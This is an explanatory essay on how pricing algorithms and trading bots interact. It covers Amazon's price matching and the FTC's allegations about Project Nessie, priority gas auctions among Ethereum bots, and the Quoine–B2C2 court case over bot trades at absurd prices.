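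Amazon's checks sometimes miss very large pricing errors. In *Bots Exploit 1-Minute Pricing Error*, Seller_m5CFZOyYOWL8C describes listing a £599 product at £10 for a minute to see how the fees would change. Buyers, whom the seller suspected of being bots, took 30 units, and 18 had shipped by the time of the post. In *Amazon pricing glitch has caused a £50,000+ loss*, Seller_mXZGABFmrYbBn describes raising a price to £199.99 and finding the product listed at £19.99 five minutes later. All 330 units sold. Yet a seller replying to the first post said that Amazon had blocked the listing immediately every time they typed 599.00 instead of 5.99. None of these accounts gives the limits that applied, so they don't show why Amazon's checks worked in one case and failed in the others.

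The default limits are hard to predict because, according to RepricerExpress, Amazon does not disclose them and says only that they depend on a product's sales history. A check based on sales history should detect a sudden fall more easily than a slow one. If a price drops a few pence at a time and the product keeps selling, the lower prices become part of the history, and a price of a penny may eventually fall within the limits.

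Narrower limits would catch more errors but would also block more legitimate prices. In *Potential Low Pricing Error*, Seller_9kRbDOuWBXqDB found that Amazon had flagged several products because its minimum prices for them differed from those in the seller's repricer. Setting limits one by one is also slow. A seller commenting on ChannelX estimated that it would take weeks for a shop with thousands of listings, though a bulk upload might be quicker. The easiest way to comply is to upload a very wide range for every product, which would stop a mattress from being listed at 1p but not at half price.

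## Amazon's price matching and Project Nessie

Amazon sells goods itself as well as running a marketplace. Its pricing program follows the prices of other large shops, many of which have programs that follow Amazon. This loop usually causes prices to get stuck. It is less dramatic than the one involving *The Making of a Fly*, but it probably affects far more purchases.

In October 2023 the Wall Street Journal described the problem, based on accounts from former Amazon employees (reprinted in The Tech Oversight Project, 2023). When a competitor such as Target.com put a product on sale, Amazon matched the price and other shops followed. After Target ended its sale, Amazon and the others stayed at the low price because they were still matching one another. Employees saw this as a "promotional spiral".

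### How one sale traps the other shops

Suppose Target, Amazon and a third shop, C, all charge $30 for a blender. Target's staff set its price by hand, while Amazon and C each use a program that matches the lowest price it finds at a rival.

| Event | Target | Amazon | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Target starts a sale | $20 | $30 | $30 |
| Amazon matches Target | $20 | $20 | $30 |
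| C matches too | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Target ends its sale | $30 | $20 | $20 |
| Amazon checks, finds C at $20 | $30 | $20 | $20 |
| C checks, finds Amazon at $20 | $30 | $20 | $20 |

Amazon and C now form a loop with a gain of exactly 1, so it stays at whatever price it is given. They may go on charging $20 for months, even though Target chose that price for only a weekend and neither of them chose it.

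Without C, Amazon would have followed Target back to $30. But if Target also used a matching program, two shops would be enough to cause the problem. At the end of the sale, Target's program would look up Amazon's price, find $20 and keep Target's price there.

The journalist Jason Del Rey reported in *Winner Sells All* that Amazon's tool would repeatedly lower a price to match a competitor, and that insiders called the result a "death spiral". (GeekWire quotes the passage.) Exact matching cannot produce a spiral by itself, but it could when combined with repeated sales. If C later cuts its price to $18 for a weekend, Amazon follows, and Amazon's price is still $18 when C's program takes over again. Each sale can lower the price, which does not rise again when the sale ends.

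A rival determined to undercut Amazon would also cause a downward price spiral. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives an example in its *Complaint* against Amazon (2023). In late 2019, the online shop Zulily promised to beat Amazon's and Walmart's prices. Amazon matched its cuts, Zulily cut further, and the "continuous price spirals" ended when Zulily stopped selling the products. If a shop always undercuts Amazon by 5 percent and Amazon always matches it, each round multiplies the price by 0.95 (the gain), so the price halves in 14 rounds.

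### Why copying might also keep prices up

The FTC objects to Amazon's matching for nearly the opposite reason. It alleges that the program copies the lowest rival price "to the penny" but never undercuts it, and copies increases as readily as cuts. Jeff Wilke, the former head of Amazon's consumer business, conceived the program. According to the complaint, he described a "game theory approach" in which Amazon would "never move first" to lower a price, and predicted that prices would go up.

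Suppose a rival shop buys blenders at $20 and sells 100 a day at $30, for a daily profit of $1,000. If it cuts the price to $27, it needs to sell about 143 a day to make the same profit. It might manage that if Amazon stayed at $30. But if Amazon matches the cut almost at once, few customers have a reason to switch, and the shop just earns $3 less on each blender. A shop that has learned this will discount less often.

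The FTC says this happened to Walmart, which in 2017 offered discounts to online shoppers who picked up their orders at a store. Amazon estimated that Walmart discounted hundreds of thousands fewer products than planned. Another competitor, Jet.com, set out to beat everyone's prices but switched to matching them within three months of its launch.

Amazon replies that the FTC "has it backwards", as GeekWire reported, and that matching other shops' low prices cannot lead to higher ones. Amazon is clearly right once a rival has cut its price, since matching gives Amazon's customers the lower price too. The FTC's argument concerns the cuts that rivals decide not to make. Both effects can occur together, so that there are fewer price cuts but each one spreads further and lasts longer. The net effect on what shoppers pay depends on numbers that neither side has made public.

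### Project Nessie in the FTC's complaint

The shops stuck at $20 in the example can leave that price only if one of them breaks the matching rule. If Amazon raises its price to $30, both of C's rivals are at $30, so C's program raises its price to match. But if a fourth shop, D, is also at $20 and also matches its cheapest rival, C and D match each other and stay at $20, while Amazon and Target are at $30. Small sellers' repricers have the same difficulty when they reset a price war against several undercutters. Amazon therefore needs to know which of its rivals will follow its price increase.

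According to the FTC, Amazon began testing whether competitors would follow its price increases in the early 2010s and found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price." In 2014 it began using an algorithm called Project Nessie on products that it sold itself. For each product, Nessie predicted how likely the cheapest rival or rivals were to follow an increase. Where the chance was good, Amazon raised its price. It kept the higher price if the rivals followed, and the algorithm restored the old price if they didn't, according to The Wall Street Journal.

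Rivals often took a while to respond, and in the meantime Amazon was more expensive than at least one of them. The FTC alleges that Amazon accepted this as long as rivals followed at least 20 percent of the time. Even with that many failures, the price increases could be profitable. Suppose Amazon sells 100 units a day at a profit of $4 each, then tries raising the price by $1. On the day of the trial it sells only 70 units and makes $350 instead of $400. If rivals then follow, it sells 95 a day and makes $475, which adds up to $2,250 more over the next 30 days than at the old price. At a 20 percent success rate, five trials would cost $250 in lost profit and produce one such gain on average. Amazon would break even with one success in 45 trials. It may have insisted on 20 percent mainly to protect its reputation for low prices.

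Amazon limited the number of products under Nessie at any time and rotated them, which the FTC says was meant to avoid a backlash. Still, in April 2018 customers bought more than 8 million items at prices set by Nessie, paying almost $194 million. Amazon sold fewer units at the higher prices but made more on each. It credited Nessie with $363 million of extra profit in 2015, $334 million in 2018, and over $1 billion for 2016 to 2018. Nearly $57 million of the 2018 figure came from books.

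The complaint does not give the size of a typical increase, but these figures allow a rough estimate. If April 2018 was an ordinary month, the extra profit for the year was about 14 percent of what customers paid for Nessie-priced goods. The increases must have made up at least that share of the price, because lost sales reduced the extra profit. An item that sold for $24 would then have cost about $21 or less without Nessie.

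Nessie normally ran around the clock, but Amazon paused it for Prime Day and the holiday season. The FTC quotes an explanation for the pauses that cites "increased media focus and customer traffic". In January 2017, after one such pause, Amazon ran Nessie on twice as many products as before the holidays to recover the lost profit. It also expanded Nessie's use that year to help close a projected $450 million shortfall in operating profit. The FTC says Amazon turned Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, when it stopped using the tool.

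### Amazon's account

Amazon says that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Project Nessie. In a statement that GeekWire printed, Amazon spokesperson Tim Doyle said that Nessie was meant to stop the company's price matching from producing unsustainably low prices. He said that it ran for a few years on a subset of products, that it did not work as intended, and that Amazon scrapped it.

| | FTC | Amazon |
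|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To lead rivals' programs to higher prices | To stop matching from driving prices too low |
| Products | Many thousands, already profitable | A subset |
| Result | Over $1 billion in extra profit, 2016 to 2018 | "Didn't work as intended" |
| End | Paused in 2019 because of regulators | Scrapped |

In both accounts, Amazon's program matched other shops' prices, Nessie departed from that matching on some products to get higher prices, and Amazon stopped using Nessie years ago. Retail Insight Network reports that Amazon's own court motion also gives 2019 as the year Nessie ended.

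Sources other than Amazon's press office support its explanation. The former employees who spoke to the Journal described the promotional spiral and said that Amazon used Nessie on it, and Del Rey's "death spiral" is the same kind of problem. Raising a price and watching whether others follow is also a sensible way out of a loop with a gain of 1, and it is hard to think of another that doesn't involve talking to competitors about prices, which would be illegal.

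But the same method works just as well from a normal price. If C follows Amazon from $20 to $30, it may also follow from $30 to $33, particularly if its program watches only Amazon. Each product's price history would be the most useful evidence. Amazon's account is largely right if Nessie mostly returned prices from $20 to the $30 charged before a sale, while the FTC's is largely right if Nessie mostly raised them from $30 to $33. My estimate of the average increase can't show which account is right, since a rise of a sixth could undo an ordinary sale or raise an ordinary price.

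The FTC alleges that Amazon was already making a profit on the products before Nessie raised their prices. That is hard to reconcile with calling the earlier prices "unsustainable", although a product can be profitable and still earn much less than usual. The program's choice of products is also evidence of its purpose, because a tool for repairing price spirals would select those with a recent sale or a very thin margin, whereas a tool for raising prices generally would need only a chance that rivals would follow.

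The public evidence seems to favor the FTC's account of how Amazon used Nessie by 2017. The number of products trapped at unsustainable prices should not depend on whether Amazon is short of profit that year. Doug Herrington, who runs Amazon's stores, also asked in January 2022 about turning on "our old friend Nessie, perhaps with some new targeting logic", which would be an odd request if the tool had failed. However, the FTC selected these quotations for a complaint, and they may read differently alongside the surrounding documents. Amazon could also have built Nessie to repair spirals and later found that it was good for something else.

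The two sides also measure the harm against different baselines. The FTC treats all of Nessie's extra profit as money that shoppers would otherwise have kept. If the $20 price was an accident that the shops would eventually have corrected by hand, shoppers lost only a few extra weeks or months at that price.

### The case against Amazon

The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. They allege that Nessie is an "unfair method of competition" under Section 5 of the FTC Act, but not that it violates the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Amazon objected that the Nessie claim came too late and conflicted with earlier Section 5 rulings. In its reply brief, Amazon (2024) added that a court should not be the first to decide that conduct permitted by the Sherman Act is unfair, because Congress gave that job to the FTC's own administrative courts.

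Judge John Chun of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington let the FTC's claim about Nessie proceed in his *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024). A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume the alleged facts are true, so the order is not a finding that Nessie did what the FTC says. Chun also allowed the separate claim that Amazon's price copying helps it maintain a monopoly, according to a summary by the law firm BCLP.

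The federal trial is now set for March 29, 2027. Chun first postponed it from October 2026 to February 9, 2027, according to MLex's *Amazon loses bid to keep October 2026 trial date*, and both sides then asked for seven more weeks. The date could change again because of California's own pricing case against Amazon. The state expected to try that case in January 2027, but a judge there has called that start unrealistic. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC disagreed over whether the federal trial must move as a result.

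As of November 30, 2026, the March date still stood, according to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026). On November 25, each side responded to the other's last major requests, and replies are due on December 23. Amazon's request, filed on October 16, was to dismiss part of the case, according to Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*. Chun will decide the case without a jury, and any remedies will come in a later, separate phase.

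Some of the evidence needed to establish Nessie's purpose may be missing. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc* records that in February 2026 the FTC accused Amazon executives of using self-deleting messages on the app Signal to hide evidence about its pricing rules. Amazon denied hiding anything. In July Chun ordered the company to hand over several documents it had withheld as confidential legal advice.

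### Bots that can be led

Whatever Amazon intended, Nessie depended on other shops' programs following its prices. Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms*, calls such programs gullible, meaning that they base their prices only on a competitor's price.

A little algebra shows how much power this gives the shop in front. Take Musolff's simple market again, with no costs and 20 − *p* units sold at price *p*. If a second seller always matches the first and they share the customers equally, the first seller's profit is

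*p*(20 − *p*) / 2

The leader earns the most at $10, the monopoly price. It no longer risks losing customers to its rival, so the price that is best for the leader is also best for the pair. The follower earns the same $50 without planning anything. Schwartz cites research by Wang, Huang, Singh and Srinivasan, which found that a learning program facing a simple rule can push prices closer to the monopoly level than two learning programs can.

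Antitrust law is hard to apply to this because it mostly targets agreements. The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke describe four ways pricing software can weaken competition. Firms can use it to carry out a price-fixing deal, they can all use the same pricing tool, they can each adopt predictable programs knowing this will discourage price cuts, or advanced programs can learn to cooperate on their own. Schwartz argues that Nessie fits none of the four neatly, since the shops used different programs and only Amazon is accused of intending the result. Schwartz adds that if every shop were gullible enough, high prices could last without anybody intending them.

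Copying rivals' prices would raise prices only if something else pushed them up first, such as a price leader like Nessie, a typing mistake or a low-priced rival running out of stock.

Schwartz's remedy is a duty of care that would require anyone who uses a pricing algorithm to make sure it is not unreasonably gullible, whether or not they meant to raise prices. There is good reason to put this duty on the followers, because they may have no incentive to fix their rules otherwise. The fly book's sellers had an incentive, since nobody would buy the book at $23 million. But a shop that Amazon leads from $30 to $33 earns more at its customers' expense, so it has no reason to complain and may never notice.

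It is hard to say what a reasonable program would do instead. A program that followed price increases only when doing so was profitable would still follow them often, and shoppers would be no better off. A rule that let programs copy price cuts but not increases would protect shoppers from copied increases, but it would also keep every shop at $20 after Target's sale until a person raised the price. Shops might respond by matching fewer sales.

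A price ceiling is a more modest precaution. If C normally charges $30 and sets its ceiling there, its program can still follow Amazon back up from $20, but not on to $33. C's owner would have to raise the ceiling whenever costs went up and would give up some profit each time Amazon tried to go higher, so few shops are likely to set one that low unless the law requires it.

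## Fee-bidding bots on Ethereum

Trading bots on Ethereum reacted to each other's bids several times a second, while shops' pricing programs usually take minutes or hours to react to each other. A bot that lost a bidding contest still paid part of its bid, unlike Overture's advertisers, who raised their bids a penny at a time and paid only when somebody clicked.

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a record of payments and trades that many computers maintain jointly and anyone can read. New transactions enter the record in batches called blocks, which arrived about every 15 seconds in the late 2010s. Anyone can see a transaction while it waits to enter a block. Miners, who assembled the blocks at that time, earned a fee from each sender. The fee was the amount of computing work the transaction needed, measured in units of "gas", times a price per unit that the sender chose. Senders state this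 gas price in gwei, or billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency. Miners usually sorted transactions from the highest gas price to the lowest, so a higher price got a transaction an earlier place in the next block.

Ethereum also hosts exchanges for digital tokens, and bots search them for mistakes. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder et al., 2019) describes one from November 15, 2018. Somebody had offered to buy an obscure token, Free Coin, at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. A bot could buy the tokens elsewhere on the same exchange for 0.14 ether and sell them to this person for 0.93 ether, gaining 0.79 ether, then worth about $267. It could put both trades into a single transaction that either completed entirely or failed, so it did not risk being left with the tokens.

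Every bot watching the exchange could find the same two offers, but only the bot whose transaction came first in the block would get the $267. Any later transaction would fail because the offers were gone.

### A priority gas auction, bid by bid

A sender can replace a pending transaction with a copy that offers a higher gas price. A bot that spots a rival's transaction can outbid it, and the two bots then keep replacing their transactions with higher bids until a miner completes a block. Daian and colleagues call this a priority gas auction.

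Two bots fought one over the Free Coin trade. In less than 14 seconds they sent 85 bids, of which Daian and colleagues print ten:

| Seconds | Bot | Gas price bid (gwei) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | A | 25.10 | |
| 1.593 | B | 25.00 | |
| 1.624 | B | 28.75 | |
| 1.679 | A | 28.81 | |
| … | | … | |
| 4.949 | A | 134.02 | wins |
| 5.599 | B | 133.76 | loses, in the same block |
| … | | … | |
| 13.383 | A | 5,834.77 | |
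| 13.416 | A | 7,716.48 | |
| 13.462 | B | 7,701.08 | |
| 13.759 | B | 8,856.24 | |

The miner fixed the contents of the winning block after about five seconds, but the bots kept bidding for another eight seconds, until news of the block reached them.

As with the fly book, the bots' rules can be worked out from the numbers. B sent 43 bids, and its last equals 25 × 1.15⁴² to two decimal places, so B raised its bid by 15 percent each time. Each of A's printed bids after the first is 0.2 percent above one of B's bids. The price rose by 15 percent a round, and a round took about 0.29 seconds, so the price doubled every 1.4 seconds, compared with every 2.9 days for the fly book.

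It is less certain that B was reacting to A. Daian and colleagues found that some bots raised their bids on a fixed schedule without looking at the rival's, a strategy they call blind raising. This can beat a bot that responds to each bid, because messages take time to cross the network. If the delay is long enough, the blind bot has already raised again by the time its rival responds. B's regular raises are consistent with either blind raising or responding whenever A outbid it. If B was raising blindly, only A was reacting to its rival, and the price would have climbed without A.

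Ethereum keeps no record of replaced bids, so Daian and colleagues set up six computers around the world to observe them. Over nine months they collected 708 million sightings of bots' transactions, many of them repeat sightings of the same bid. Most of the auctions were between two bots.

They also used the blockchain's records to calculate that, by early 2019, bots had earned at least $6 million from trades that, like this one, made a sure gain in a single transaction. Most of these opportunities attracted only one bot, so the auctions account for only part of that sum. In the median trade, the bot kept 65 percent of the revenue after paying its fee, though this excludes the cost of its failed attempts.

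### Why losers paid, and what that did to the bidding

B's losing transaction also went into the block. Miners include failed transactions because the sender must still pay for the computing work done before the failure. B's attempt used 33,547 units of gas and A's successful one used 113,265, so B paid roughly 30 percent of what winning with the same bid would have cost. A paid $5.13 in fees to win $267, and B paid about $1.52 for its failed attempt.

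A loser's payment gives both bots a reason to bid more than the prize is worth. Suppose the prize is $100, the loser pays 30 percent of its last bid, and the two bots take turns going $10 above each other. By the time A has bid $100, neither can still make a profit:

| Bot to move | Its last bid | Rival's bid | Result if it stops | Result if it raises and wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | $90 | $100 | −$27 | −$10 |
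| A | $100 | $110 | −$30 | −$20 |
| B | $110 | $120 | −$33 | −$30 |
| A | $120 | $130 | −$36 | −$40 |

A stops bidding at the last line. B wins the $100 with a bid of $130, so it loses $30. A loses $36, and the miner collects $166.

With very small steps, a bot that has bid *b* for a prize of *V*, and would pay a share *c* of its bid if it lost, has a reason to continue as long as *V* − *b* is greater than −*cb*. That puts the limit at

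*b* = *V* / (1 − *c*)

If losers pay nothing, the bidding stops at the value of the prize. If they pay 30 percent of their bids, it can reach 1.43 times that value, and if they pay their full bids, it has no theoretical limit. Economists call this kind of contest a dollar auction.

The bots in the example plan only one move ahead. A bot that planned further ahead might never enter, or might bid low because it expected to pay for failed transactions. Flashbots, a research organisation that later built a replacement for these auctions, argues that many bidders did bid low for this reason.

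The Free Coin bots came close to the limit. Given the gas they actually used, a winning bid would have broken even at about 6,960 gwei, and the limit was about 9,900. B's last bid was 8,856. If the block had closed at that moment, B would have paid about $339 for the $267 prize, and A would have paid about $88 despite losing. They avoided these losses because the block had already closed, undetected by either bot, when the bids were around 134 gwei.

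### Raising by the smallest step

The winners usually made money, even though both bots can end up worse off. Daian and colleagues explain this with a model in which the bots settle into a kind of cooperation.

The model depends on the random timing of blocks. A miner could complete a block at any moment, so a bot that was leading with a low bid had some chance of winning cheaply. This made early bidding worthwhile, and both bots gained if the price climbed slowly. If the bots had known when a block would close, they would have saved their serious bids for the last instant, and competition would have pushed those bids close to the full value of the prize.

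The most common version of Ethereum's software passed on a replacement bid only if it was at least 12.5 percent higher than the sender's previous bid. Six of the smallest allowed raises take a bid from 25 gwei to 51 gwei. Some bots raised their bids by 70 percent at a time, and six raises of that size take a bid from 25 gwei to 603 gwei.

In the model, two bots take turns at agreed intervals, and each raises its bid by the minimum. If one bids early or raises by more, the other immediately bids so high that neither can profit. Breaking the pattern therefore pays only if the block closes before the rival can respond. Daian and colleagues estimated the delay at 0.1 seconds, and the chance of a block closing in that time is

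1 − *e*^(−0.1/15) ≈ 0.7 percent

The paper shows that at such speeds neither bot gains by breaking the pattern. With a three-second delay, breaking it could be worth the risk.

The bids moved in the direction the model predicts. Early bots used many different step sizes, but over time their typical raise converged on 12.5 or 15 percent. Daian and colleagues do not claim that the bots cooperated perfectly, and the convergence is weaker evidence of cooperation than it looks. A bot not designed to cooperate would also use a small step, because it only needs to be slightly ahead when the block closes. Operators whose bots overpaid may also have gone out of business. Whatever the reason, smaller steps left more of the prize for the winner.

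### What it cost everyone else

Each new bid replaced the same bot's previous one, so the 85 bids for the Free Coin trade left only two transactions in the block. An auction between two bots wasted the block space of one failed transaction, however long the bidding lasted.

Flashbots' *Quantifying MEV* adds up this waste from January 2020 to early 2021. MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from controlling which transactions go into a block and in what order. Failed attempts to capture MEV cost their senders $4.5 million in fees and used enough gas to fill 4,500 blocks, less than 0.2 percent of the roughly 2.6 million blocks Ethereum produced in that time. The paper covered only eight trading and lending systems, so the actual waste was probably greater.

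Ordinary users also paid higher fees when bots competed with them for space, but Flashbots did not measure by how much. In one auction, the winner bid 51,600 gwei when the average transaction paid 94. The winner paid the miner 12 ether of its 16.7-ether gain, and a losing bidder paid another 1.18 ether.

Daian and colleagues worried more about the miners. One block in their data contained a trade worth 101.6 ether, while the miner's standard reward was 3 ether. A miner might therefore prefer to discard a finished block and make a new version in which it took the trade itself. If miners did this often, nobody could rely on a recent transaction. Daian and colleagues were warning about this incentive and did not report that miners had acted on it.

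### Sealed bids from 2021

Each auction ended when a block was mined, but the next opportunity started another. In January 2021, Flashbots opened a private channel between bots and miners, which moved most of the bidding out of public view.

A bot using the channel sends its transactions to miners through a relay, with a bid attached. The bids are sealed and the auction is first-price, so rivals can't see a bid and raise their own in response. Bots can make payment conditional on the trade's success, so a losing bot pays nothing and leaves no failed transaction in the block.

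Miners adopted the channel quickly. Weintraub, Ferreira Torres and colleagues (2022), in *A Flash(bot) in the Pan*, estimate that miners using it had 62 percent of Ethereum's computing power by March 2021 and 98 percent by May. Gas prices fell steeply in early April, which could mean that ordinary users benefited. But prices rose again from September, when nearly all miners were still using the channel. They suggest that some bots had left by then because the channel earned them too little. The paper shows only that use of the channel and gas prices changed together, and general demand for Ethereum could have affected both.

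Large miners earned more than twice as much from these trades as they had before sealed bidding, and the bots' share shrank. *Flash Boys 2.0* had predicted this shift. A bot that can bid only once, without seeing its rival's bid, has to offer nearly the whole prize. By contrast, the winner of the open auction over Free Coin kept 98 percent of the prize.

### Builders and rollups, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Ethereum replaced miners with validators, who deposit money instead of supplying computing power. Most validators now leave assembling blocks to specialist builders. The builders collect sealed bids from bots, put together the most profitable block they can, and bid against each other to have the validator use their block.

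Rapid bidding has returned in the auctions between block builders. *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (2024) finds that the ten leading builders each averaged between 6 and 50 bids per block, and *Strategic Bidding Wars in On-chain Auctions* (2023) describes builders that answer rivals' bids, wait until the last moment or bluff. But a losing builder pays nothing, so it has no loss to limit by bidding more than the block is worth to it, and its bids use no block space.

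Glamsterdam, a planned upgrade, would write this division between builders and validators into Ethereum's rules (Chowdhary, *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation*, 2026). As of late November, developers had scheduled it for a test network on December 15, 2026, but had not set a date for Ethereum itself (EconoTimes, *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation*, 2026).

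Bots now waste far more space on rollups, which are cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum. Many rollups hide waiting transactions, so a bot cannot tell where a profit will appear. It therefore keeps sending transactions that check prices and trade only if they find a gain. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* follows one such bot on Base, a large rollup. The bot earned $0.12 from a successful trade and made about 350 failed attempts for every success. These bots compete more through the number of attempts than the size of their bids.

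Flashbots found that in early 2025 such attempts used more than half of the gas on several rollups while paying less than a tenth of the fees. It was developing an auction to replace them, so it had an interest in reporting a high figure, but other estimates are also high. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* attributes 51 percent of the gas on Base in early 2025 to this kind of trading, including successful trades, but only 7 percent on Arbitrum, another rollup. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* estimates that wasteful attempts used about a quarter of the gas on both Base and Arbitrum in 2025. Even the lowest of these figures is many times the share that failed attempts took up on Ethereum in 2020. A transaction on these rollups often costs only about a cent, so each user loses very little.

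Some rollups still have priority gas auctions, but in a form that prevents the escalation of 2018. Base sorts transactions by fee, but bots can't see each other's pending bids, so each has to guess what to offer. In July 2025 Base replaced each two-second auction with ten 200-millisecond auctions. In *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026) compared 3,032 competing bots with 8,053 similarly active addresses that did not compete, and estimated that the change cut the bots' fees by 59 percent. Prices on different exchanges have less time to drift apart in a shorter round, so the profit at stake is usually smaller. The share of all transactions that failed rose from 7.8 to 11.4 percent between June and August, but Anchuri and colleagues could not establish whether the shorter rounds caused this.

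Arbitrum One, Arbitrum's main network, adopted priority gas auctions on September 23, 2026, according to Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61*. Its previous system auctioned a fast lane for a minute at a time, and three bidders won nearly all of the auctions. The proposal for the change, *Transition Arbitrum One ordering policy to Priority Gas Auctions* (2026), sets rounds of 125 milliseconds and keeps waiting transactions hidden. It also moves a transaction that misses a round up the next round's queue, as if it had offered a higher fee, so bots can delay users who bid little or nothing but cannot easily shut them out.

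## Two crypto markets where bots bought at absurd prices

Ethereum's bots drove up fees because they had rivals to outbid, but in two other cryptocurrency markets, prices became absurd after most of the rivals had gone. In April 2017, software on a Singapore exchange bought ether at about 250 times the market price. In March 2020, bots got more than $8 million worth of ether from the lending system MakerDAO for nothing. Programs completed these trades without human approval, whereas nobody seems to have paid millions for the fly book.

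### Quoine's empty order book, April 2017

Quoine ran an exchange for bitcoin, ether and other currencies. The facts come from the trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (Singapore International Commercial Court, 2019), and the appeal judgment, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020).

A trader on such an exchange can place a limit order, which has a set price and stays in a list called the order book until somebody accepts it. A market order to buy has no price limit, so the exchange fills it from the cheapest offer in the book, then the next cheapest, until the trader has bought the full amount, however high the prices get.

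Most of those offers came from Quoine itself. Its "Quoter Program" read prices at four other exchanges and placed buy and sell orders based on them. Quoine's chief technology officer, Mario Gomez Lozada, estimated that the company made about 98 percent of the market-making trades on its exchange. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords for security reasons but forgot to update the Quoter Program, which could then no longer read outside prices and stopped offering ether for bitcoin. The alert for this kind of failure was off. Few people were trading ether for bitcoin on Quoine that week, so the program's old offers lasted until April 19.

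The thin order book then triggered forced purchases. Two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and a trader named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine to speculate. Quoine's software constantly checked whether borrowers could afford to buy back the ether they owed, using the offers in its own order book to calculate the cost.

Suppose a trader owes 100 ether and has 5 bitcoin. If the order book has at least 100 ether for sale at 0.04 bitcoin each, buying back the debt would cost 4 bitcoin and the loan is safe. If it has only 50 at that price and the next 50 cost 0.10 each, the repayment would cost 7 bitcoin. The software then calculates that the trader cannot repay, even though the price of ether has not changed anywhere else.

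Late on April 19, the software made this finding about Pulsar and placed market orders to buy ether on its behalf.

| Time (GMT) | Bitcoin paid per ether | Whose offers |
|---|---|---|
| 23:31 | 0.039 to 0.042 | Quoine's old offers and some of Pulsar's own |
| After those ran out | 0.05 to 1 | Other traders', and another of Pulsar's |
| 23:52 | 9.99999 and 10 | B2C2's |

Tomita's forced purchases began a minute later. Together the two customers bought 309.25 ether from the trading firm B2C2 for 3,092.5 bitcoin. (The trial judgment counts seven trades and the appeal judgment 13, with the same totals.) B2C2's software used rough values of $1,200 for a bitcoin and $50 for an ether in its safety checks. At those values, the customers paid $3.7 million for about $15,000 worth of ether.

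The buyers didn't have $3.7 million. Pulsar's account held 13.5 bitcoin, but Quoine's software charged it more than 3,000 bitcoin without checking the balance. At the market rate, 13.5 bitcoin would have paid for all the ether that B2C2 sold that night.

### B2C2's fallback price

B2C2 was an English company whose software quoted prices on 15 exchanges. For each currency pair, the software read the 20 best offers, ignored very small ones, and set its own price slightly better than the best of the rest. The software would stop working if the order book was empty, so its main designer, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen, made it always add invented "deep prices" to its own copy of the book. For sales of ether, the deep price was 10 bitcoin per ether.

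Boonen had first used a number close to infinity, then one that worked out at about 50 bitcoin per ether, and in June 2016 he chose 10. He wanted a price that B2C2 would not regret selling at, but low enough that an exchange would not reject the order. B2C2 also limited the size of its orders, but it calculated size by multiplying the amount of ether by the internal value of $50 instead of the price on the order, so the limit could not stop it from charging too much.

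A fallback price is an ordinary programming precaution. B2C2's program regularly sent out orders at its deep prices, and they normally went unfilled because other traders had better offers in the book. The fallback was harmless as long as there was either a competing seller or a sensible limit on the buyer's side, but Quoine's exchange had neither on April 19.

There was some feedback in this episode, but it ran inside Quoine's own software. Each forced purchase used up the cheapest offers, which raised Quoine's calculation of the cost of buying back the ether still owed. B2C2's offers did not cause the first forced purchases, which began 21 minutes before those offers appeared, while B2C2's software was holding back to limit its risk after selling a lot of ether elsewhere. Other traders' programs did raise their offers as the book emptied, to as much as 25 times the market price, but the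 trial judge found it unclear why. They may have been reacting to one another or using fallback prices of their own.

The final jump from 1 bitcoin to 10 can be explained without a feedback loop, because Boonen had entered that figure ten months earlier. One working bot with enough ether to sell at around 0.04 bitcoin would have prevented the whole episode.

### Whose knowledge counts

Nobody at either company noticed the trades until the next morning. Boonen was surprised and looked for errors in both systems. At 6:15 he emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Pulsar urged Quoine to cancel the trades, and Lozada did so that day. By then B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, and B2C2 sued to keep its profit.

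Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". A month before the trades, Quoine had posted a risk statement that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but both courts held that the statement had never become part of its contract with B2C2.

Quoine's main remaining defence was that the trades were a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side knew of the mistake. If the other side only ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside, but only if that side also behaved improperly. In an earlier case, customers ordered hundreds of S$3,854 printers that a website had listed at S$66, and they lost in court because they had realised the price was an error. In Quoine's case, programs made the contracts, and no person on either side knew about them at the time.

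The trial judge, Simon Thorley, compared trading programs to a kitchen blender. Such machines have no knowledge of their own, so a court has to look at the person who made them work as they did. For a trading program that is the programmer, so Thorley asked what Boonen had known when he wrote the code. He found that Boonen considered a sale at 10 bitcoin possible but unlikely, had not thought in detail about how one might happen, and had not set out to exploit other people's errors. Thorley wrote that Boonen's choice was opportunistic but not "sinister". The judgment also lists seven precautions that would have saved Quoine, or very probably would have, including a working alert, a check on customers' balances, and a permitted price range for forced trades.

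In February 2020 the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld B2C2's contract claim by four judges to one. The majority agreed that the programmer's knowledge counts, but held that it counts until the contract is formed, not only when the program is written. It also counted the knowledge of whoever is running the program. A trader who discovers a fault and leaves a bot running to profit from it therefore cannot rely on having written the code in good faith.

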